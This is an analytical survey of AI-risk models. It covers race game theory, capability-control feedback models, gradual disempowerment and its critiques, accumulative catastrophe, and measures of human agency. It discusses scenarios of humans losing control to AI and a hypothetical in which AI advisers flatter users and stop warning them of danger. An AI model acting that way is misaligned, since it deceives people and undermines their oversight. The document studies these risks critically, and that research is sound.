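Here a is how fast the uncontrolled part of capacity generates more capacity, and k is how fast that part provokes a response. If k is smaller than a, capacity grows exponentially. If they are equal, it grows linearly. If k is larger, capacity eventually levels off. WillPetillo and colleagues emphasise that only the ratio of k to a determines which of these happens, while everything else affects the timing and the level at which growth stops.

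For a pause on AI, however, that level is crucial. If the limiter starts at zero, capacity levels off at its starting value times k / (k − a). Suppose that capacity starts at 0.2, on a scale where 1 is full AGI:

| k divided by a | Final capacity |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 |

With a ratio of 1.1, the limiter eventually stops capacity growth, but only after capacity has gone far beyond AGI. Delay also lets capacity grow further. If capacity doubles every year and the response starts two years late, then even with a ratio of 2, capacity stops at 1.6 instead of 0.4.

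The team had not yet tested how sensitive the full model is to its parameters. It describes the result of combining so many uncertain claims as "somewhat arbitrary" and uses the simulation mainly to check its own reasoning. If a run looks implausible, the team reconsiders the logic. This is a sensible way to find a missing arrow, but a plausible graph is then no evidence that the model is right, because the team has already corrected the implausible ones. The list of gaps it found when it had to turn vague ideas into equations is probably more useful than the graphs.

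Subtracting a limiter from a capacity is also a problem. Sienicki and Sienicki define a similar "capability-control gap" but point out that neither capability nor control has an agreed unit of measurement. They also note that a widening gap can be safe if the safeguards began with a large enough margin, and that a constant gap can already be dangerous.

Longterm Wiki's *AI Risk Feedback Loop & Cascade Model* has a summary in its metadata, labelled as written by a language model, that gives growth rates of 2.5-fold a year for AI capabilities and 1.2-fold for safety. The summary also describes the reinforcing loops as two to three times as strong as the balancing ones. It is unclear who chose these figures or what data they came from. At those growth rates, capabilities would be 98 times higher after five years and safety 2.5 times higher, but nobody could check the safety figure without a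 unit for safety. I would not use either figure as an estimate.

### Does falling behind make people less careful?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this arrow on 338 people recruited online. Each participant played a company in a race against one other. In every round both chose "Safe", which moved them forward one step, or "Unsafe", which moved them one and a half. They also earned points:

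| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, and only a winner, could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group.

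The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected more caution at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in each group. They also expected people's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, and it did not. Participants in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That group is not directly comparable because 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

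The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once wins the race and adds only a ninth of the maximum risk, which raises expected earnings to 109, 103 or 99 points, depending on the group. The first Unsafe choice is therefore nearly as profitable when the maximum risk is 90% as when it is 10%.

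The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of how choices depended on the previous round and the players' positions. Its full version gives these estimates:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Only the participant chose Unsafe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

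Falling behind was associated with less caution mainly after a round in which both players had been careful. Among participants who had themselves chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely than those behind to choose Unsafe again. Even the 26% figure is only barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each participant's first move (p = 0.113).

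The rival's last move is a better predictor. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The association is smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance in another analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these associations as the effect of one move on the next.

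They also simulated a population with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move but differ in their first move. The simulation roughly reproduces how often each group chose Unsafe. None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the simulation supports an arrow from the rival's recklessness more than one from the rival's lead. In the earlier causal loop diagram, the laboratory responds to its rival's progress, but this evidence suggests that the arrow would be better drawn from the rival's testing time.

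Theory also gives reasons to doubt that the arrow always has the same sign. Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, describes competitive pressure as the amount by which extra effort raises the chance of winning. It is high when rivals are evenly matched and low when one is so far behind that effort makes no difference. If the chance of winning follows the S-shaped curve common in race models, a little extra effort helps a player with a 50% chance about five times as much as one with a 5% chance.

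*Information Hazards in AI Races* is a game-theoretic model of what rivals know about each other. In the model, a developer that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk, so revealing rivals' capabilities can make a disaster more or less likely. Following Sterman's advice about ambiguous arrows, a mapmaker could draw one path from falling behind to a desperate attempt to catch up, and another from falling behind to leaving the race.

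### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

Unlike the experiment's setbacks, which hurt only the winner, an AI catastrophe would also hurt the loser. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that this removes the catastrophe's power to deter. In Tan's model, first released in December 2025, two rivals each consider deploying AGI. The leader pays a cost I. With probability p, the AI is safe, and the leader gains V while the follower gets a share S of that value. If the AI is unsafe, each of them loses D.

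Leader's payoff = (1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

Follower's payoff = S × p × V − (1 − p) × D

The loss from a disaster, (1 − p) × D, appears in both lines. A rival who compares leading with following can cross it out, and prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S) × p), however large D is. Suppose that I is 8, p is 80% and the winner takes everything:

| | If D is 100 | If D is 1,000 |
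|---|---|---|
| Leading beats following if V is above | 10 | 10 |
| The leader expects to gain overall if V is above | 35 | 260 |
| The two rivals together expect to gain if V is above | 60 | 510 |

If D is 100 and V is 20, a rival will deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so, because following would be worse. Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region". This region gets wider as the possible disaster gets worse.

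Danger can even speed up the race if each rival believes its own AI would be safer. Leading then has an extra benefit equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%, and D is 100, that benefit is 10. This exceeds the cost of 8, so the developer would deploy a worthless AI just to stop its rival from deploying one. A reader could draw this as a plus sign on the arrow from perceived danger to speed. The sign would be minus for a developer who thought its rival was more careful, but few developers probably think that.

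Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alarms everyone, will not slow the race unless it leads to new rules that change the payoffs. One such rule would require developers to pay a deposit before deployment, which they would lose if they deployed without a safety certificate. The deposit raises the cost of leading but not of following, so it does not cancel out when the two are compared. But to produce the choice that is best for both rivals together, the deposit would have to be twice D, which Tan admits is impossible if D is the loss from global ruin. Another remedy is to share the prize. In the example where D is 100, giving the follower about 42% of the value has the same effect.

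This qualifies the public-reaction loop in the pause model. An accident can still slow AI development if it leads to public anger and legislation, but in Tan's model the developers' own fear is not enough to slow it.

### When a pause is in a state's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from similar ingredients. They published their model in May 2026. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if the winner paused, there is none. Racing also makes a state more likely to win. For two equally capable states, with the settings the authors use for well-informed enemies, the probabilities work out as follows:

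| State's choice | Rival's choice | State wins | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50% | 0% |
| Race | Pause | 82% | 12% |
| Pause | Race | 18% | 12% |
| Race | Race | 50% | 15% |

In the paper's model, C is the harm from a catastrophe, measured against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. A state does better by pausing if C is above about 1.6 when its rival pauses, or above about 8.9 when its rival races. Between those values, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

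The two models make different assumptions about whether a state's own restraint changes the probability of catastrophe. Tan compares leading with following and omits the case where nobody deploys. Somebody deploys under either choice, and the risk is the same whoever it is. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state whose rival has paused can keep the risk at zero by pausing too, whereas racing raises it to 12%. If the rival is racing, pausing only cuts the risk from 15% to 12%, which is close to the cancellation Tan describes.

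The arrow from perceived danger to a slower race is therefore strong if both sides can still hold back and weak once one has started to sprint. Tan makes a similar point about timing, contrasting the model with an earlier one from RAND in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In the RAND model, a large enough catastrophe can make cooperation stable.

Roussel and colleagues also find a situation they call "Subversion", in which the leading state pauses and the weaker one races. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both pause, the weaker state can raise its own chance from 12% to 38% by racing, and will do so unless C is above about 3.6. In this model a weaker state has more reason to be reckless, as the usual race diagram suggests. But the model gives racing no downside except the risk of catastrophe, so even a state with almost no hope of winning keeps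 racing if C is below about 4.2. Adding a realistic cost for data centres would give such a state a reason to stop.

The model optimistically assumes that a pause removes all risk yet still lets the paused state win the race to superintelligence, so "pause" here is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. The model also ends when one state succeeds. If the loser went on to build its own system, the winner's caution would protect the world less. The paper acknowledges this, along with the limits of a game with two players and a single decision.

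Their evidence that governments are approaching the threshold is indirect. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes between 2023 and 2025 as signs that people increasingly fear a loss of control. People may well be more afraid, but we can't tell from a poll in which 61% of Americans say that AI threatens humanity whether a government values C at 1 or at 10. Governments and companies also kept investing in AI, which could be evidence that they had come to place a higher value on W, the advantage of winning, as well.

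In both models, a smaller prize for the winner would help. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 in the table's example, the two thresholds for C fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible has a similar effect, because neither state can be sure that a sprint would win. Tan, by contrast, expects the race to speed up when each side is unsure how close its rival is to the goal. Inspections could reduce fear about the rival's progress while both sides are far from the goal, but near the end they might show the weaker side that it is about to lose and provoke it to rush deployment.

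### More rivals, more regulation

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a group whose risky activity threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. In the model, only the most reckless member determines which levels of activity are stable. An arrow from "average concern about AI" to "speed of the race" would therefore be misleading, because alarming already careful developers would not slow the race.

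Polborn also finds that adding a second competitor creates the danger, but that adding more makes the group less reckless. Roussel and colleagues instead expect more players to leave less room for a pause, and base this on a 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Anyone who adds the number of competitors to a diagram has to choose between these results or explain which kind of race the diagram represents.

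The arrow from regulation to public benefit has the same problem. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier race model that Han helped to develop, finds that if AI supremacy is achievable soon, developers who ignore safety are bound to win, at a cost to society. But the individual's best choice conflicts with society's only under certain conditions, so regulation is not always called for. If supremacy is a long way off, society sometimes does better when developers take more risks, and a regulator who enforced caution would then do harm.

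## Feedback accounts of gradual disempowerment

The models of the AI race all include a decision to deploy something dangerous, but gradual disempowerment does not require one. In *Gradual disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that humans could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. In their account, companies, governments and audiences replace people with AI one role at a time, because the AI is cheaper or better, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

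### Why institutions serve people now

Large institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have until now needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both kinds of influence in the economy, culture and the state.

A company has to pay its workers, and they spend their wages on things they want, which gives other companies a reason to make those things. If AI systems do the work, most people lose their wages and with them much of their say in what the economy produces. They also lose the jobs in which people decide what to build and where to invest. This may happen in stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone.

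Cultural ideas that ruined the people who held them have tended to die out. A community that forbade its members to work would soon have fallen behind its neighbours. This would no longer happen in a society that didn't need human labour. AI systems may also produce most of what people read and watch, and pass ideas to one another. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay that builds on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, compares these ideas to a virus adapted to one species that sometimes infects another. The virus doesn't depend on the second species to survive, so nothing limits the harm it does to that species.

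A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and those people can refuse. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work and are often less responsive to them. AI could put every government in that position. Politicians might still sign the laws while AI systems draft, explain and carry them out. Officials might come to regard human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk.

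Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a decline in human influence over one system speeds its decline in the others. Money pays for media and political campaigns, so people who lose their income also lose cultural and political influence. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to protect their incomes. And if people come to believe that AI ought to make the decisions, they stop resisting in all three systems.

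### The loop, reconstructed from prose

Kulveit and colleagues make this argument in words. In the notation of a causal loop diagram, a reconstruction of the central loop is:

replacement of people by AI → (−) institutions' need for people → (+) people's influence over institutions → (−) rules and customs that favour replacing people → (+) replacement of people by AI

The loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. As replacement increases, institutions need people less, people lose influence, rules and customs favour AI more, and replacement speeds up.

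The arrow from influence to rules is the weakest because it assumes that people would use their influence to slow their own replacement. They might do so as workers, but as customers and patients they often want the cheaper or better AI service. Following Sterman's advice on ambiguous arrows, a mapmaker should draw the workers' and customers' paths separately. The customers' path has the opposite sign and forms a balancing loop, so the outcome depends on which path is stronger.

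A reinforcing loop also amplifies change in either direction, so the signs of its links don't show whether human influence will rise or fall. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of the paper, Tom Davidson asks why the economy, culture and the state would not keep one another in good condition, given that they start that way. For the loop to reduce human influence, something must first lower it. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition does this, because an employer who keeps human staff when rivals do not may go out of business.

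The signs also don't show how far influence would fall. Suppose people have 100 units of influence and lose 10 on the first trip round the loop. If each trip takes away half as much as the one before, the total loss approaches 20. If each takes away 10% more than the last, people have nothing left by the eighth trip. The argument does not establish which case applies or whether a trip takes a year or a generation. One reader on the forum LessWrong wanted *Gradual disempowerment* to include more concrete scenarios and more empirical claims.

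Other authors have described similar loops, also in prose. *Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture the leading role. Written with signs, its loop is:

harmful drift in culture → (+) harmful drift in politics → (+) badly designed economic rules → (+) AI adoption → (+) harmful drift in culture

This loop has no minus signs, so it is also reinforcing. *Memetic Capture* calls culture the entry point, although a closed loop can start anywhere. It cites only a 2014 work for its claim that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections, which is weak support for the only arrow that can be checked today. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a shorter loop, in which AI-run operations move so fast that organisations need even more AI to keep up.

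Diagrams of the argument are rare. Chin's flowchart of gradual loss of control is based on Kulveit and colleagues' economic scenario but leaves out the feedback. *Human empowerment in an AI society* has a sketch that links processes such as competition and centralisation to the conditions that make them harmful and to possible remedies. Its author says that the links come largely from intuition and that the sketch may confuse more than it explains.

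The argument lacks a good diagram, but it covers a possibility that the takeover maps miss. Carlsmith's chain requires AI systems that seek power, and MTAIR's routes to loss of control require misaligned AI or destructive competition. Kulveit and colleagues' account has no bad actor, because each replacement may look sensible to the person who makes it, and humans lose control gradually, not on a particular day. A government therefore has nobody to stop and no event to prepare for. These features also make the account hard to refute, because it predicts that there will be no crisis.

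### Small harms and a final shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms from AI gradually wear down society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's illustration takes place in 2040. By then manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, the erosion of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights have all been building up for years. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals hack smart refrigerators and mirrors to steal people's identities. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. The collapse then unfolds as follows:

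1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts stop essential services, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
3. Protests and riots break out.
4. After years of disinformation, people are too divided and distrustful to help restore order.
5. Small errors in AI systems grow worse in the confusion and spread the failure to hospitals and communication networks.
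6. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to act together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.
7. So many systems have failed together that civilisation may never recover.

A stock-and-flow model with invented numbers shows how gradual losses can make a shock unsurvivable. Society's resilience starts at 100 points, and each year harms remove 10 and repairs restore 6. Society can survive a shock that removes 30 points after 17 years, when resilience is 32, but not after 18, when it is 28. Raising repairs to 8 points a year would keep the same shock survivable for about twice as long, a remedy that someone who studied only the shock would miss.

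The scenario does not isolate the effect of fragility very well. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could be enough once society is fragile, but the example is a simultaneous attack on three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A better test would compare the effects of the same small shock on a resilient society and a weakened one.

It is also difficult to show that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread everywhere, but societies kept functioning and largely recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would last.

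One of Kasirzadeh's diagrams plots the severity of harm over time, with a sudden jump for the decisive case and a rising zigzag for the accumulative one. Two others show harm spreading through networks of connected institutions. The diagrams are schematic, and their links have no signs or rates. Kasirzadeh recommends system dynamics simulations as a next step and does not specify where the critical thresholds lie.

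### When the threat damages the response

Both accounts invite the question of why people would not simply intervene. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* offers an answer: some threats damage the capacity to respond to them. One of its cases is a city that gradually falls under the control of organised crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses, bribe the police and build a reputation that silences opponents. Each success makes the next one easier. The post has no diagram, but the loop is simple to reconstruct:

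criminals' power → (−) the city's capacity to respond → (−) criminals' power

The loop is reinforcing because it has two minus signs. The post divides the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (being able to do it) and coordination (getting people to act together). In the city example, bribed detectives weaken the city's ability to act, and fear keeps neighbours from organising.

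The post's most useful idea is that the critical threshold comes well before total defeat. Suppose the police can jail ten gang members a month and the gang recruits eight, so it shrinks. If witness intimidation then cuts the number jailed to seven, the police still have 70% of their original capacity but have lost control, because the gang now grows and can intimidate more witnesses.

The same reasoning applies to gradual disempowerment. People who get most of their information from AI may be slow to notice what they are losing. Once people no longer do the work, they may lack the skills to take it back. *Superintelligence Strategy* also describes this danger, comparing AI to a power grid that nobody can switch off without immense harm.

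The post applies the same pattern to HIV, cults, burnout and toxic companies. It suggests that most existential risks would involve such a spiral, but says it offers no tight argument for this. A pattern that fits so many failures predicts little about any one of them unless someone can estimate how fast the threat grows and how fast the response weakens. The HIV case does suggest a link with Kasirzadeh's account, since HIV kills indirectly, by destroying the immune system so that an otherwise minor infection can be fatal.

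### Would people still own the machines?

Davidson's main economic objection is that people could lose their wages and still have income. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may push those wages down to the cost of their computing power, leaving the systems nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. In a podcast interview, Rob Wiblin similarly asked Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud how people could become poorer if they own the AI systems and receive the profits.

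Davidson grants that ownership might be very unequal. Imagine an economy of 100 people with a total income of 100, of which 60 is wages, shared equally, and 40 goes to ten owners of capital. The 90 people without capital receive 54. If AI takes all the jobs and total income stays the same, those 90 receive nothing and the ten owners receive everything, so humans still receive 100% of income. Whether the 90 lose power to AI or to ten other humans matters for the map, because the causes and remedies differ, though it may not matter much to them.

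Kulveit and colleagues replied in the comments that property rights depend on a state that enforces them. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If everyone lives on dividends or benefits, they depend much more on the state continuing to act in their interest, which is what is in doubt. One co-author added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter pointed out that such restrictions apply at least as strongly to AI systems, so they favour well-connected humans over other humans and do not explain how AI gains relative to people.

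A better reply is that an AI-run company might buy chips, energy and more AI systems as business expenses, which would direct much of the economy towards AI even if no AI system had a taxable income. Davidson called this a distinctive way for the economy to shift towards what AI systems prefer. This spending would also escape a tax on AI wages. But human shareholders could still demand dividends, so the mechanism would work only if they also lost practical control of the company.

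The two sides also disagree about how much ownership determines culture. Davidson expects people with money to pay for culture that helps them flourish, and to copy others who are visibly doing well. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want. Anonymous political accounts run by people with very little money can influence the opinions of billionaires. This shows that wealth does not protect people from bad ideas, although these billionaires have generally kept their wealth.

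### Honest advisers and kings without power

Davidson finds it even harder to see how the most powerful people could lose control. A few dozen people lead the dominant governments and AI companies. If researchers have solved alignment, those leaders can ask truthful AI advisers where events are heading, and they have every reason to cooperate once they hear the answer. With signs, the objection describes a balancing loop:

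loss of human influence → (+) warnings from AI advisers → (+) corrective action → (−) loss of human influence

The loop works only if leaders listen and can act. A co-author observed that political leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. Another suggested that a leader might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI takes over. If many leaders accept such bargains, the others have to compete with them. Cooperation also creates a dispute over who gets the benefits.

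Kulveit replied that AI systems will serve institutions. Officials may approve decisions they do not really make if a government's AI systems are loyal to the government as a whole, while a country whose systems are loyal to the president personally has become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials who saw this coming would not change the systems' goals, and why a system loyal to the state would neglect the state's formal purpose of protecting its people. Kulveit's answer works best for large bureaucracies, where no one person has the authority to change the goals.

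*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* makes a similar point about giving everyone a loyal personal AI. In its illustrative example, individuals hold 60% of the world's agency, and companies and states hold 20% each. Suppose personal assistants double what individuals can achieve, while the much larger AI systems of companies and states increase their abilities tenfold. The individuals' share falls to 23%, even though every assistant is perfectly loyal. If everyone's abilities grew by the same factor, the shares would not change. The dispute is therefore about who can afford more and better AI, as well as about loyalty. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* was unsure whether Kulveit and colleagues doubted that everyone would get a loyal AI or that this would be enough.

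Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument. In it, about 20 AI companies compete for users who prefer to be flattered, so they gradually stop selling systems that tell the truth about where society is heading. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, and treat warnings as attacks. The advisers then give fewer warnings as the danger grows, which disables the balancing loop. Davidson found this more convincing than expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to answers they can't check. Davidson roughly guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved alignment are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

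Part of this gap comes from the word "aligned". Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well, and he thinks disempowerment could still happen with such systems. Davidson expects such systems to help people notice and fix the problem. Millions of them could also work on improving alignment, so AI might not stay slightly misaligned long enough for gradual disempowerment to finish.

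Legal control raises the same issue. Kulveit compared future leaders and owners to the British monarch, in whose name officials collect taxes that the monarch can no longer spend. A commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way because they knew what had happened to them. The example shows that a formal title can outlast real power, but it fits a violent takeover followed by surrender better than a gradual loss of power.

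For voters, it matters more who decides what they vote on. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which elections continue for decades while representatives approve AI recommendations that no human can understand. Voters could still elect someone who promised to reject the recommendations, but keeping that promise would depend on enough people still knowing how to govern without AI advice.

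### The missing balancing loops

A more general criticism is that these accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh treat people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. The workers that AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. In signs:

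replacement of people by AI → (+) grievance → (+) organised resistance → (−) replacement of people by AI

This loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), which proposes a measure of welfare under automation, acknowledges a similar loop as a limitation of its model: automation raises inequality, which causes political instability, which restrains further automation.

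Jedlička is right that a map without such loops will exaggerate the danger. But the historical examples are less encouraging, because the looms and threshing machines stayed, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the revolts against them was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If AI reduces that need, the balancing loop weakens as AI replaces more workers, so resistance would have to come early. Kulveit and colleagues expect that security forces equipped with AI could suppress a later revolt.

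Resistance can even strengthen the process. Kasirzadeh describes governments that increase surveillance, citizens who resist it, and governments that respond with still more surveillance. Each step in this loop increases the next. Jedlička's charge that Kasirzadeh leaves out negative feedback is slightly too strong. The zigzags in Kasirzadeh's severity diagram represent partial recoveries, and a footnote discusses the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. But Kasirzadeh does not say what causes the recoveries.

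Two of Jedlička's other points are harder to answer. The first is that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as depositors who fear that a sound bank will fail can cause it to fail. Public anger could therefore arrive before most of the replacement happens, which would remove much of the delay from the balancing loop. The second is that countries differ. The European Union's labour protections might absorb job losses that would cause turmoil elsewhere, and China's government can control deployment more tightly. Kulveit and colleagues predict a "global" loss of influence, so they need to explain why no large country would be an exception. Economic and military competition is the obvious explanation, but its strength is also unquantified.

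Davidson argues that people must prepare for a sudden takeover in advance, but because gradual disempowerment is slow, they can study it as it begins and respond with the help of much better AI. The city under organised crime is a counterexample, because its ability to respond declined along with everything else. *Policy myopia* adds that governments tend to rush from one visible emergency to the next while neglecting slow losses. Waiting is reasonable only if someone can measure influence well enough to detect the decline before it passes the threshold.

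### Attempts to measure and simulate influence

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that no widely accepted measure exists. They propose one based on social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. A coalition is "decisive" if its members can settle a decision by agreeing. A decisive coalition is "minimal" if losing any one member would end that power. They track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

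Take a council of five that decides by majority, so that any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. There are ten such coalitions. If AI systems replace the human members one by one, the composition changes as follows:

| AI members | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
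| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The first replacement removes six of the ten three-member all-human coalitions, although humans still hold four of the five seats. After the third, humans can no longer decide anything without an AI vote, and the AI members can decide without a human vote. The minimal coalition size stays at three throughout, so tracking it alone would not show these changes.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI reduces human agency. AI can gain votes, as in the table, institutions can cut the number of humans who decide, or AI can control the agenda, for example by choosing which two of 20 proposals reach the council. Counting votes in the final decision would miss agenda control, so an analyst has to treat the selection of proposals as a separate decision.

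Their end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would also fit this description, so distinguishing AI control from ordinary tyranny requires checking who belongs to the coalition. The method suits councils, courts and boards better than markets or culture, which have no membership lists or vote counts.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines one person who relies on an AI for advice. It requires any measure of control to reflect steering rather than luck, to have a meaningful zero and one, to show how much the person has lost, and to work without assumptions about which goals are likely. Existing measures fail at least one of these tests. For instance, the well-known measure POWER would give a high score to someone who gets everything they want whatever they do, even though that person is lucky and steers nothing. Another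 measure counts how many outcomes a person can bring about, regardless of whether they want any of them.

Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence). They do not specify how that influence is distributed, so a democracy and a society run by a small ruling class could receive the same score.

Figures on how many people use AI are easier to collect but can be misleading. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code may have gained power over what they build, and suggests supplementing such figures with interviews. *Who's in Charge?*, which studies conversations with language models, also does not count deferring to an AI as disempowerment in itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling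 AI systems. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI might even increase people's control over their circumstances, a possibility that a measure would exclude by definition if it counted every handover as a loss.

The simulations cover only parts of the process. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose skills when they delegate work. It cites a study in which doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths in the colon detected 21% fewer once they had to work without it. In the model, human skill is stable until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, and then it collapses. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their skill in the model, and occasional AI breakdowns also help because they force people to practise. The threshold is a useful warning that gradual change can have a sudden effect, but the exact figure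 is less reliable, because the paper uses the same equations with different settings to explain both pocket calculators and the slave economy of ancient Rome.

*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a feedback loop between human thinking, data quality and the ability of language models. In the simulation, people who rely more on AI produce less varied writing, which developers then use to train the next models. Past a certain level of reliance, the system settles into a state with less diversity and poorer results. The simulation could form one part of a model of cultural decline, but it does not represent who makes which decisions.

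*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a forum post, simulates political power and concludes that the time to intervene runs out around 2027. Its author puts the probability of stable autocracy above 50% but expects parts of the post to be wrong. In this outcome a few humans rule the rest, which Davidson distinguishes from gradual disempowerment.

None of these simulations joins the economy, culture and the state in one feedback loop, which Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on. The pause model from AI Safety Camp comes closer by connecting economic dependence on AI to lobbying and weaker regulation, but its central quantity is AI capability. To test the disempowerment argument, a modeller would have to add human influence as a stock and estimate how quickly replacing people with AI reduces it and how quickly resistance restores it.

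## The maps' assumptions compared with events up to late 2026

Some of the maps' boxes and arrows can be checked against events up to December 2026. A map can contain a wrong prediction or lack a box for something that later happened. A question the mapmakers deliberately left open is not a mistake. Cottier and Shah's 2019 diagram consists mostly of such questions, and ASI-PATH lists routes to disaster without saying which are likely, so outright errors are hard to find.

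The eight comparisons below were chosen with hindsight. They cover only boxes and arrows for which there is some evidence, and leave out most of what the maps contain, including everything that happens after an AI takes over. One correct box is also weak evidence for the rest of its pathway. For example, if events had proved Carlsmith's first two propositions, that APS systems are feasible and that there are strong incentives to build them, the risk would rise from 5% to about 10% with the other four estimates unchanged, and those four steps would still be uncertain.

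| Map | Node or arrow | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 diagram | "Agentive AGI?" (left open) | Mixed: agents are common, but they work in groups on tasks people set |
| 2019 diagram | "Modularity over integration?" (left open) | Still open, and a third arrangement is missing |
| 2019 diagram | "ML scales to AGI?" (left open) | Favours yes |
| ASI-PATH | Routes to a seed AI | The actual route falls under "other" |
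| MTAIR | Hardware and AI progress as separate inputs | Supports the separation, but the two affect each other |
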